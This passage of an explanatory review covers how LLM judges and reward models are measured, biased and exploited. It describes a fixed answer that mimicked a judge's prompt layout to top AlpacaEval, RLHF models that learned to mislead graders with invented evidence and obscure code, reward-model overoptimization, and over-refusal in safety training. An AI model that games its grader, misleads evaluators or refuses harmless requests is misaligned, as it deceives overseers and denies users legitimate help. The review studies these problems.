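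Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 agreed with users 87%, 84% and 83% of the time without ties, but 64%, 53% and 54% with them. Claude and GPT-3.5 more often called a tie or changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, so only about half of their comparisons counted towards the higher figures. When ties are left out, a judge can score well by calling a tie whenever the choice is hard.

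GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on the quality gap between the models. It was about 70% for models with similar win rates and nearly 100% when one model was far better. Agreement is likely to be closer to 70% when a developer compares two versions of the same model.

### Cohen's kappa

If *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement between two raters and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

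$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a grader each approve 90 of 100 customer-service answers. They approve the same 85 answers and reject the same 5, so they agree on 90%. But two raters who each approved 90% of answers at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A grader that approved everything would also agree with the person on 90% of the answers, but its kappa would be 0.

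Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the person and the grader each approved half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. This makes it risky to compare kappas from datasets with very different mixes of good and bad answers.

### Twenty-one judges on three tests

*Reliability without Validity* used about 541,000 verdicts collected from 21 model judges in March and April 2026. The judges were tested on MT-Bench, which has human votes, JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labelled for correctness, and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs with one preferred answer each. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa.

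The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance probably explains only about half of it. With three equally common verdicts (A, B or tie), 85% agreement should give a kappa of 0.78. The reported kappas are much lower, probably because they include ties while the raw agreement leaves them out. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included. Counting ties therefore lowers agreement from 85% to 66%, and correcting for chance then gives a kappa of 0.49, which fits the 2026 results well. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only 10 points, close to what the correction for chance would produce.

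Judges' rankings also differed between tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Some of these changes mean little, because the kappas on MT-Bench are so close together that a small difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so the differences there are real. Llama picked the correct answer 66% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while Claude Opus 4.6 picked it 96% of the time. A team that chose its judge by agreement with people's preferences could therefore get one that is poor at recognising correct answers.

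Qwen 3 8B was the clearest case of a consistent judge with a strong bias towards one position. It scored 0.992 for consistency, yet chose that position about 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it about 50% of the time. The researchers recommend testing any judge for position bias before using it, however consistent it is.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

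No judge can agree with everyone when people disagree among themselves. Suppose that on every pair of answers, a share *m* of people prefer the more popular one. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

The best possible judge always picks the answer that most people prefer. On MT-Bench, two people agree 81% of the time when ties are excluded. If the majority is the same size on every pair of answers, the best possible judge agrees with a random person 89% of the time. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it agrees with them only 81% of the time. The highest agreement a judge could reach on MT-Bench is therefore between 81% and 89%.

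GPT-4's 85% agreement in 2023 was already in that range. This also means an automated judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without judging quality better than they do, because it only has to match the majority.

The ceiling may explain why newer judges have hardly improved on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer graduate students preferred. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which span two years of OpenAI's models, had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, their kappas rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61.

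### Data analyses judged by the people who requested them

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes from people with their own tasks, whereas MT-Bench's raters judged answers to questions that someone else had written. A user uploads a dataset with a request and picks one model. The site adds a second model, runs both as agents that write and execute code, and shows the two finished analyses without the models' names. The user then votes for one analysis and cannot call a tie. On average, an analysis took 12 minutes to run and produced ten figures, and the report was 13 pages long. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons.

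Of the 1,751 votes for which users gave one or more reasons, 60.9% cited completeness, 48.5% accuracy and 31.8% better charts. Sun and colleagues also tested which measurable features were associated with winning, after accounting for which two models were competing. More figures, more tables and a longer running time were each independently associated with winning, while the number of words made no clear difference. An analysis with a typical advantage in the number of figures (one standard deviation) would beat an otherwise equal one about 63% of the time. The extra figures may not have caused the wins, since a more thorough analysis tends to need more of them.

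Three model judges then voted on 500 of the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. A coin toss would agree half the time, so these rates correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.33.

Whether 67% is a poor result depends on how often two users with the same task would agree. Nobody knows that rate because each pair received only one vote. By the calculation above, 67% could be the best any judge can do if the rate is only 56% to 67%.

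But inconsistent voting can't be the whole explanation, because users and judges favoured somewhat different features. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the judges, and the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6%. The judges were more likely than users to choose the analysis that had made more tool calls (67.9% against 60.6%) or produced more files. If users had the same preferences as the judges but applied them less consistently, they would have favoured every feature less strongly than the judges did.

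The judges also ranked the 12 models differently from the users, with correlations of 0.46 for Luna, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.64 for Sonnet. Some of the mismatch is noise, since 500 comparisons give an average of fewer than eight per pair of models, and six of the models had similar ratings in the full set of votes. Han and Kim's judges, which also had kappas of about 0.3, reproduced Chatbot Arena's order almost exactly, but with over 100 comparisons per pair. More verdicts would probably raise these correlations, but they wouldn't remove the effect of a difference in taste between judges and users.

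### Which side measures quality?

In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the three judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. In one pair about survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as death or equipment failure, all three judges preferred the report by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of them noted that it allowed for subjects whose outcome was still unknown and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user preferred the other report, which had better figures.

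The evidence that users were misled by attractive charts is weak. The judges' own ratings determined which report counted as more correct, and no statistician checked them. A judge's vote for the report it rated more correct shows only that its vote and rating are consistent. The users' 40.5% is also just 15 pairs out of 37, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

Users' votes are, almost by definition, the better measure of the quality users perceive, and an automated judge that disagrees with a third of them is a mediocre substitute. Users also know what they need the analysis for. Someone preparing a presentation may reasonably choose the report with usable charts, even if it discusses uncertainty less well.

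The automated judges may well be a better guide than users to whether the conclusions are sound. Sun and colleagues suggest that users look for the main findings rather than check the method, and few people would notice a mishandled survival analysis from its charts. Zheng and colleagues found some sign that people overlook things when they vote. When people disagreed with GPT-4 and were shown its reasoning, they called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time, though some may just have deferred to a confident explanation. To settle the question, researchers would need to have independent experts check the reports, or ask the users again after they had relied on the results.

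Until then, a developer needs both users' votes and the judges' verdicts. A model trained only on the votes could learn to add figures, and one trained only on the verdicts could learn to make tool calls and generate files that users don't much want.

### Predicting one user's satisfaction

Judges did even worse at predicting how a particular person would react. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a personalised "deep research" tool, which searches scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. It infers a profile of the user from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor the report and carries out those the user approves. The researchers first tested it in the usual way, with simulated users and model judges, and it did well.

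They then interviewed 21 computer-science researchers for 90 minutes each as the participants used the tool on their own questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 profile statements, proposed actions and parts of reports that they judged. The remaining 27% revealed nine common faults that none of the automated measures had detected. For example, some profiles overstated what the user knew, and some proposed actions would have narrowed the report too much.

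Balepur and colleagues next tested whether model judges could detect these faults with explicit guidance. Four judges received a definition of each fault, six worked examples and the same background material as the user, including the papers. They then predicted whether the user had liked or disliked an output. None did significantly better than always predicting the more common answer.

The judges may still have had some ability to tell disliked outputs from liked ones. The researchers matched each disliked output with two that the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two times in three. A judge that flagged 60% of the disliked outputs and correctly passed 70% of the liked ones would be right just as often, but its kappa would be 0.29, compared with 0 for always guessing "liked". Such a judge could help a team decide which outputs to examine first, though users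 would have liked half the outputs it flagged. Balepur and colleagues also accept that another prompt, or a judge trained on more user feedback, might do better.

### Dietitians, psychologists and software engineers

An automated grader that agrees with ordinary users can still disagree with experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 requests in their own field (*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, 2024). GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, which may be just one request out of 25.

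In their explanations, the experts identified problems that the judge, GPT-4, often overlooked. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short, plain answers that wouldn't overwhelm a patient.

The researchers then showed the same answers to ten members of the public per field, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. GPT-4 therefore predicted the public's preferences better than the experts'. Current automated judges are much better at recognising correct answers than GPT-4, so the gap with experts may have narrowed since 2024.

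A recent study of coding, *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), found much closer agreement with experts. It describes a benchmark of 60 programming tasks by the data company Surge AI. For each task, senior engineers wrote a list of specific requirements, typically about 22. In an invented example from the paper, a system receives automatic messages from partner companies, and the coding agent must either make sure that messages the system fails to process aren't lost or warn the user that they could be. The grader is also an agent, which reads the record of the work, inspects the code and runs it.

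To test this kind of grading, software engineers labelled attempts at tasks from Surge AI's wider collection, and a second engineer repeated the work on five tasks. On 293 verdicts about single requirements, three model graders agreed with the first engineer 85% to 86% of the time, about as often as the second engineer did (85%). All these rates may be somewhat too high. When the model graders were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before confirming or overturning it, which could have made the engineers more likely to agree with the graders and with each other. GPT-6 Sol, which produces the benchmark's published scores, was not one of the three graders tested.

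### What separates high agreement from low

The table sets the graders' agreement with people beside people's agreement with each other, where researchers measured it.

| Source | Judgment | Grader and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Better answer, no ties | 85% | 81% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Better answer, with ties | 66% | 63% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Better answer, dietitians | 64% | 75% |
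| Szymanski and colleagues | Better answer, psychologists | 60% | 72% |
| Sun and colleagues | Better data analysis, own task | 66–67% | Not measured |
| Heiner and colleagues | Whether code meets a requirement | 85–86% | 85% |
| Heiner and colleagues | Better of two coding attempts | 60–93% | 93% |

The last column shows that GPT-4's 66% agreement on MT-Bench was about as high as another person's, while its 64% agreement with dietitians was clearly lower than a colleague's. A team that knows only the grader's agreement rate can't tell which of these situations it is in, but can find out by having a second person label some of the same answers.

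Clear criteria help graders agree with experts because they leave less to taste. In a study by Heiner and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the first engineer on 86% of individual requirements. When choosing between two whole attempts, it agreed with that engineer on only 9 of 15 pairs, while the second engineer agreed on 14. Fifteen pairs are too few to be sure that Astra was worse at choosing. Still, choosing between attempts means deciding how much each requirement matters, and a grader and an engineer who agree on which requirements were met may disagree about that. Strict criteria can also leave out things users care about, in which case the grader and the engineer's agreement covers only part of what matters.

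Graders also do better when they can check the work. A coding grader can run the program to check whether it fails, but GPT-4 could not test whether a reply would distress a patient. The best judges scored over 95% on JudgeBench, where answers can also be checked, while no judge exceeded 85% on MT-Bench's preferences.

Information about the user's purpose matters most when the quality of an answer depends on who asked for it. Bodhwani and colleagues' judge missed fewer failures than people who had read only the transcript, but it had access to the customer's goal, which a short description could state completely. The researchers who used the deep-research tool had needs that were harder to write down, and the judges couldn't infer them from the papers. Some participants rejected a proposed action only because they doubted the tool could carry it out. Balepur and colleagues concluded that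 problems like this can be found only by asking the user.

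## Experiments that expose grader bias and its effect on training

An agreement rate measures how often a grader and a person differ, but doesn't explain why. To find the cause, researchers change one feature of an answer that shouldn't affect its quality, keep the rest the same, and see whether the verdict changes. They can then attribute any consistent shift to that feature. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 such features, including length, position and assertive tone. Most of the judges it tested showed severe biases, and even a strong one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was highly susceptible to several.

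### Order, length and style

To test for order bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, swapping their positions the second time. A changed verdict doesn't prove bias. Suppose a judge changes its choice on 30 pairs out of 100. If it chose whichever answer came first in 15 of those pairs and whichever came second in the other 15, the changes were probably random. If the split is 28 to 2, position decides the close cases, as it probably did for the biased judges in *Reliability without Validity*.

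Length bias is harder to test because longer answers usually contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore compared original answers with both padded and truncated versions. All the judges preferred the complete answers to the truncated ones, so only the padded versions revealed a difference between judges. The Gemini and Llama judges favoured the padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked them down.

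Unlike Arena's style control, these experiments can show that length causes a judge to change its verdict. But they don't show how much length matters in ordinary use, because the researchers choose how much filler to add and which answers to compare. Suppose filler raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 80% when the two answers are equally good, and has no effect when one is clearly better. If one comparison in five is between equally good answers and the rest have a clear winner, a developer who pads every answer gains 6 percentage points overall, not 30. Remeli and Hardt found that repetition works mostly as a tie-breaker, which fits this pattern.

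### The answer that ignored every question

In the most extreme demonstration, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues submitted one fixed text as the answer to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its length-corrected win rate was 86.5%. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge model misidentified which parts of its prompt were answers. The result showed that a cheat could top the leaderboard, but little about the scores of developers who weren't cheating.

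Many newer benchmarks use rubrics that split the judgment into separate yes-or-no requirements. The same text submitted for every question should fail almost all of them, and it can't pass a test that runs the model's code. Rubrics make this kind of cheating harder but don't rule it out, because a judge that reads the answer can still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in it.

### Judges that favour their own answers

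A judge that gives its own answers the highest marks may be biased, or its answers may be the best. To tell which, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check. Twelve models wrote code, and each judged whether its own code and the others' would pass particular tests. The researchers measured how often each judge wrongly passed code that had failed, then divided the rate for its own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

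Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. A large ratio can come from small error rates, however, and GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. If that judge's own code fails one test in ten, the bias adds only about one point to its score out of 100.

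GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot than other models'. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all the judges had assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty doesn't explain all of the effect. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, where difficulty may explain most of it.

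Rubrics seem to reduce self-preference. On a test of following precise instructions, such as not using commas, self-preference was much weaker when judges checked requirements than when they chose between two answers. It was also less consistent than on code, with only two judges clearly above 1.

The researchers also tested the judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that include matters of taste, such as tone. After adjusting for general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other judges did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher. Four of the twelve judges, including both Llama models, were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models. HealthBench has no answer key, so GPT-5's higher scores may reflect real strengths in its answers that the panel missed. That explanation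 can't apply to the code experiment, where tests establish whether each program works.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) re-examines earlier findings of self-preference on questions with known answers. A judge that got a question wrong may well choose its own wrong answer over a correct one simply because it finds the question hard. The paper therefore compares these choices with the same judge's votes for a similar model's wrong answers. It reports that after this comparison, only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference.

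Other recent experiments found no self-preference. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 marked both models' answers against rubrics. Each judge gave the two models average marks of around 0.87, differing by at most 0.012. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own work well above other models', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work highly. The apparent self-preference across judges disappeared after the researchers adjusted for quality and removed two overly lenient judges. Labels stating whether the work was the judge's own did bias the marks, which is a good reason to hide authorship from judges.

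Self-preference therefore depends on the judge and the task. A company that grades its products with its own model should measure the effect for that judge and task.

### Five points, ten points or a hundred

For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Both groups could give fractional scores, so a 0–5 scale allowed distinctions as fine as a 0–100 scale. The researchers used an intraclass correlation to measure how closely the models' average scores matched the students'. This correlation equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher.

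| Scale | All six benchmarks | MT-Bench (open questions) | STS-B (similarity of sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over the 0–100 scale could easily be due to chance. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the differences between scales within MT-Bench or STS-B are even less reliable. The type of task affected agreement far more than the scale did.

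The weak result for the 0–10 scale may be due more to the people than to the models. The six models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others, and the women agreed with each other slightly better on it than on the 0–100 scale. But agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. One or two people who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused much of the drop, so switching an automated judge to a 0–5 scale because of this study may bring no benefit.

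The scale can still affect a judge's marks. After the researchers converted each model's marks to a common range, its marks on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of only 0.74 on MT-Bench. Some of that variation might also appear if the judge marked the same answer twice on the same scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors* (2026) addresses this by comparing judges' sensitivity to the direction of the scale with how much their marks vary on repetition.

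### How audits can find bias that isn't there

The limits of a rating scale can make a fair judge look biased. To measure whether judges favour their own company's models, researchers often compare how far judge A places model A above model B with how far judge B does. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, used this method and estimated a same-company bonus of 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese.

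Suppose two judges mark out of 5 and agree that model A's answers deserve 4.8 and model B's deserve 4.0. Judge A, which comes from the same company as model A, is strict and takes 0.3 off every mark, so it gives 4.5 and 3.7, a gap of 0.8. Judge B is generous and adds 0.5 to every mark. It would give 5.3 and 4.5, but the scale stops at 5, so its gap is only 0.5. Judge A therefore seems to favour its own company's model by 0.3 points, although neither judge favours either model.

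*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether showing a judge an earlier score influences its marks. The marks shifted even on answers scored well below the maximum, so the scale's upper limit can't have caused all the shifts.

Rounding can also make two biases appear to interact when they don't. Suppose a judge starts at 3.0 and adds 0.3 for a confident tone and 0.3 for headings, but can report only whole numbers. An answer with either feature alone gets 3.3, which rounds to 3, while an answer with both gets 3.6, which rounds to 4. An auditor would conclude that the features have no effect separately but add a full point together. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, demonstrated this problem in audits of how models treat people with several identities, such as a particular caste and gender. They built datasets in which no identities interacted.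 On rounded answers, their own method reported at least one interaction in 20% of the datasets, against a target of 5%, and every published alternative did so in at least 73%.

Flawed test material can also mislead an audit. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an experiment that compared judges' ability to spot false answers in Turkish and English. A setting had accidentally cut one model's false answers to a few words, which produced a 32-point difference between the languages. Reading some of the answers would have exposed the mistake, but collecting more verdicts wouldn't have, because the effect was statistically robust.

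Many evaluations try to prevent bias by not letting judges score models made by their own company, but this can also distort the results. *CompanionBench* points out that the judges left to score one model may be stricter than those left to score another. Suppose three judges would give each of two equally good models scores of 6, 7 and 8. The model from the strictest judge's company loses the 6 and averages 7.5, while the one from the most generous judge's company loses the 8 and averages 6.5.

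### Training against an imperfect reward model

A model can learn to exploit its grader's biases during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 OpenAI study that measured this most carefully, used a large reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much.

The researchers first used this reference model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and scored the results with the reference model. In one version, called best-of-*n*, they generated *n* answers with the language model and kept the one the proxy scored highest. In the other, they trained the language model by reinforcement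 learning.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the reference score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The constant *α* describes the early improvement, and *β* describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

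| Answers the proxy chooses from | *d* | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would choose from 60,000 answers and get a worse result than by choosing from 10. The researchers settled on the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it at 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*.

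Normally distributed errors would have made the gains smaller but would not have caused the fall, so the proxies must also have made other kinds of errors, such as overrating unusual answers that rarely appeared in their training data.

Larger proxies and more training data improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its original answers had much the same effect as stopping early.

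Some training methods learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments serve as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so the models had also learned to exploit other features.

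*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Using a reference model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, it found that the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the developer lets the model move, equal to *d*² in the earlier notation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Letting the model move further without collecting more data eventually brings no benefit and risks making the answers worse.

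All these experiments used a model as the standard of quality. They show that optimising an imperfect score can reduce quality, but they can't show at what point users would notice.

### When people are the graders

Training can also exploit the mistakes of human graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with human feedback. They asked people to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems within 3 to 10 minutes. Training made people more likely to approve the answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

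The researchers had not instructed the models to deceive anyone. On the reading task, the trained model learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the simple checks people tried. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but many users spend even less than three minutes checking an answer. A preference vote right after such training would show an improvement, even though only the model's ability to persuade had improved.

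### Which tests of a reward model predicted users' votes?

Before spending money on training, developers want to know which reward model will produce the model that users prefer. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 project that tested this with real votes. The team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. It used nine reward models to select which answers to reinforce and trained a separate copy of Llama on each one's selections. It then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, along with three models without this training for comparison, and collected 12,190 votes.

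Five copies scored 11 to 38 points higher than the original Llama. The other four scored 2 to 6 points lower, which is within the margin of error, so nearly half the reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect.

The team compared these results with tests of the reward models that required no training. The best predictor was how often a reward model chose the answer in a pair that an Arena user had preferred. How well it ranked whole models had almost no correlation with the outcome. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, the highest of the nine reward models, but it matched only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest. The copy trained on its choices scored 1173, compared with 1178 for the original.

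A likely reason is that training requires a reward model to distinguish between similar answers from the same language model. Ranking whole models is easier because errors can average out. A judge that ranks models correctly may therefore be a poor guide for training.

The prediction improved further, to a correlation of 0.80 with users' votes, when LMArena gave most weight to the categories where a reward model was weakest, such as maths or following instructions. This makes sense if training exploits the reward model's weak spots, but 0.80 is the best result from many combinations, and with nine models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.95.

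A reward model's accuracy on pairs is also an imperfect guide to the results of training with it. Choosing the longer answer matched 59.8% of votes on hard prompts, and three of the nine reward models matched fewer. Yet training with one of those three, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, produced a copy that beat the original by 22 points. When the team adjusted the votes for style, a reward model's accuracy on users' preferences predicted the votes slightly less well, while its accuracy at choosing correct answers predicted them as well as before. Accuracy on preferences had probably predicted the unadjusted votes partly because reward models gave higher scores to some of the same kinds of presentation that users preferred.

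## Safety training: what graders reward and what users accept

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or limit its answers to requests that could lead to harm. Graders and users can rate these answers differently without either being wrong, because the user usually wants a full answer while the developer's grader applies a policy meant partly to protect other people. Refusals may partly explain why people's ratings of the Llama 2 models on safety prompts were negatively correlated with the models' benchmark scores.

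### How developers score a safety gain

The most direct measure is a policy grader, a model that checks an answer against the developer's rules and marks it safe or unsafe. A refusal detector checks only whether the model declined, but some benchmarks use refusal as their measure of safety. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2024) tested 22 models on 5,694 risky requests and scored each model by how often it refused. Scores ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

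A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a control close to this, with components trained only on a fixed refusal message. Their GPT-4o judge rated 98% to 100% of the control's answers safe in four categories of harmful request, but gave them only about 5 out of 10 for informativeness.

Developers therefore add a test of needless refusal, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *ORFuzz* (2025) describes two common tests. XSTest has 250 harmless and 200 harmful handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless and 600 harmful prompts. *ORFuzz* counts a refusal as needless only if the request is harmless and the model declines it for safety reasons. Declining to give today's weather because the model has no access to it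 doesn't count.

A helpfulness grader is still necessary, because an answer can be useless without being a refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures "useful compliance", which requires an answer to be helpful, correct and not a refusal.

Reading any of these scores alone can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless look-alikes. The developer adds an instruction to be careful, and the model now refuses 98% and 50%. The safety score has risen by 14 points, but the model is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to distinguish things from their readiness to say yes, measures that ability as

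$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of harmful requests refused, *F* is the share of harmless ones refused, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. In the example, *d′* is about 2.0 before and after the change.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that the standing instructions developers give a model changed its general readiness to refuse more consistently than its ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. Similarly, in *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

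Models' scores on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, did not correlate significantly with how often they needlessly refused the new questions in *SSP-Bench*. A good score on one such test is therefore weak evidence that users will get few needless refusals.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed its safety training in 2025 to reduce the conflict between refusing and helping. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned either to answer fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works badly for dual-use requests, which ask for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. The model may give one person full technical details but refuse someone who words the same request differently.

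The new method, called safe-completion training, focuses on the model's answer. The model may give general information on a sensitive subject while withholding details that would make harm substantially easier. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

In the first stage, a model receives each request with the relevant safety policy, reasons about it and writes an answer. A model judge removes unsafe answers, and the model being trained learns from the rest without seeing the policy. It learns to choose among a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with reasons and alternatives.

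The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models. One scores the answer's safety, *s*, and the other its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a clear explanation of why the model is declining. The invented scores below illustrate the incentives this creates.

| Answer to a dual-use request | *h* | *s* | Reward |
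|---|---|---|---|
| Full details that clearly break the policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer that breaks it slightly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General information within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, the flat refusal would get 1.1 and the dangerous answer 1.0, so the training would barely distinguish them. Multiplication gives a clearly unsafe answer no credit for helpfulness, but still rewards safe answers that are more helpful than a flat refusal.

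OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair were similar to its o4-mini model and differed only in their safety training. The other pair were o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed from o3 in many ways besides safety training. All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

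In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Helpfulness also rose in both pairs, including by more than a full point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts in the controlled pair.

Much of that last gain follows from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, a refusal with safety information 2, and concrete alternatives 3. A model that has learned to offer alternatives will therefore score higher whether or not the user wanted them. The graders also scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so the averages for two models can cover different sets of prompts.

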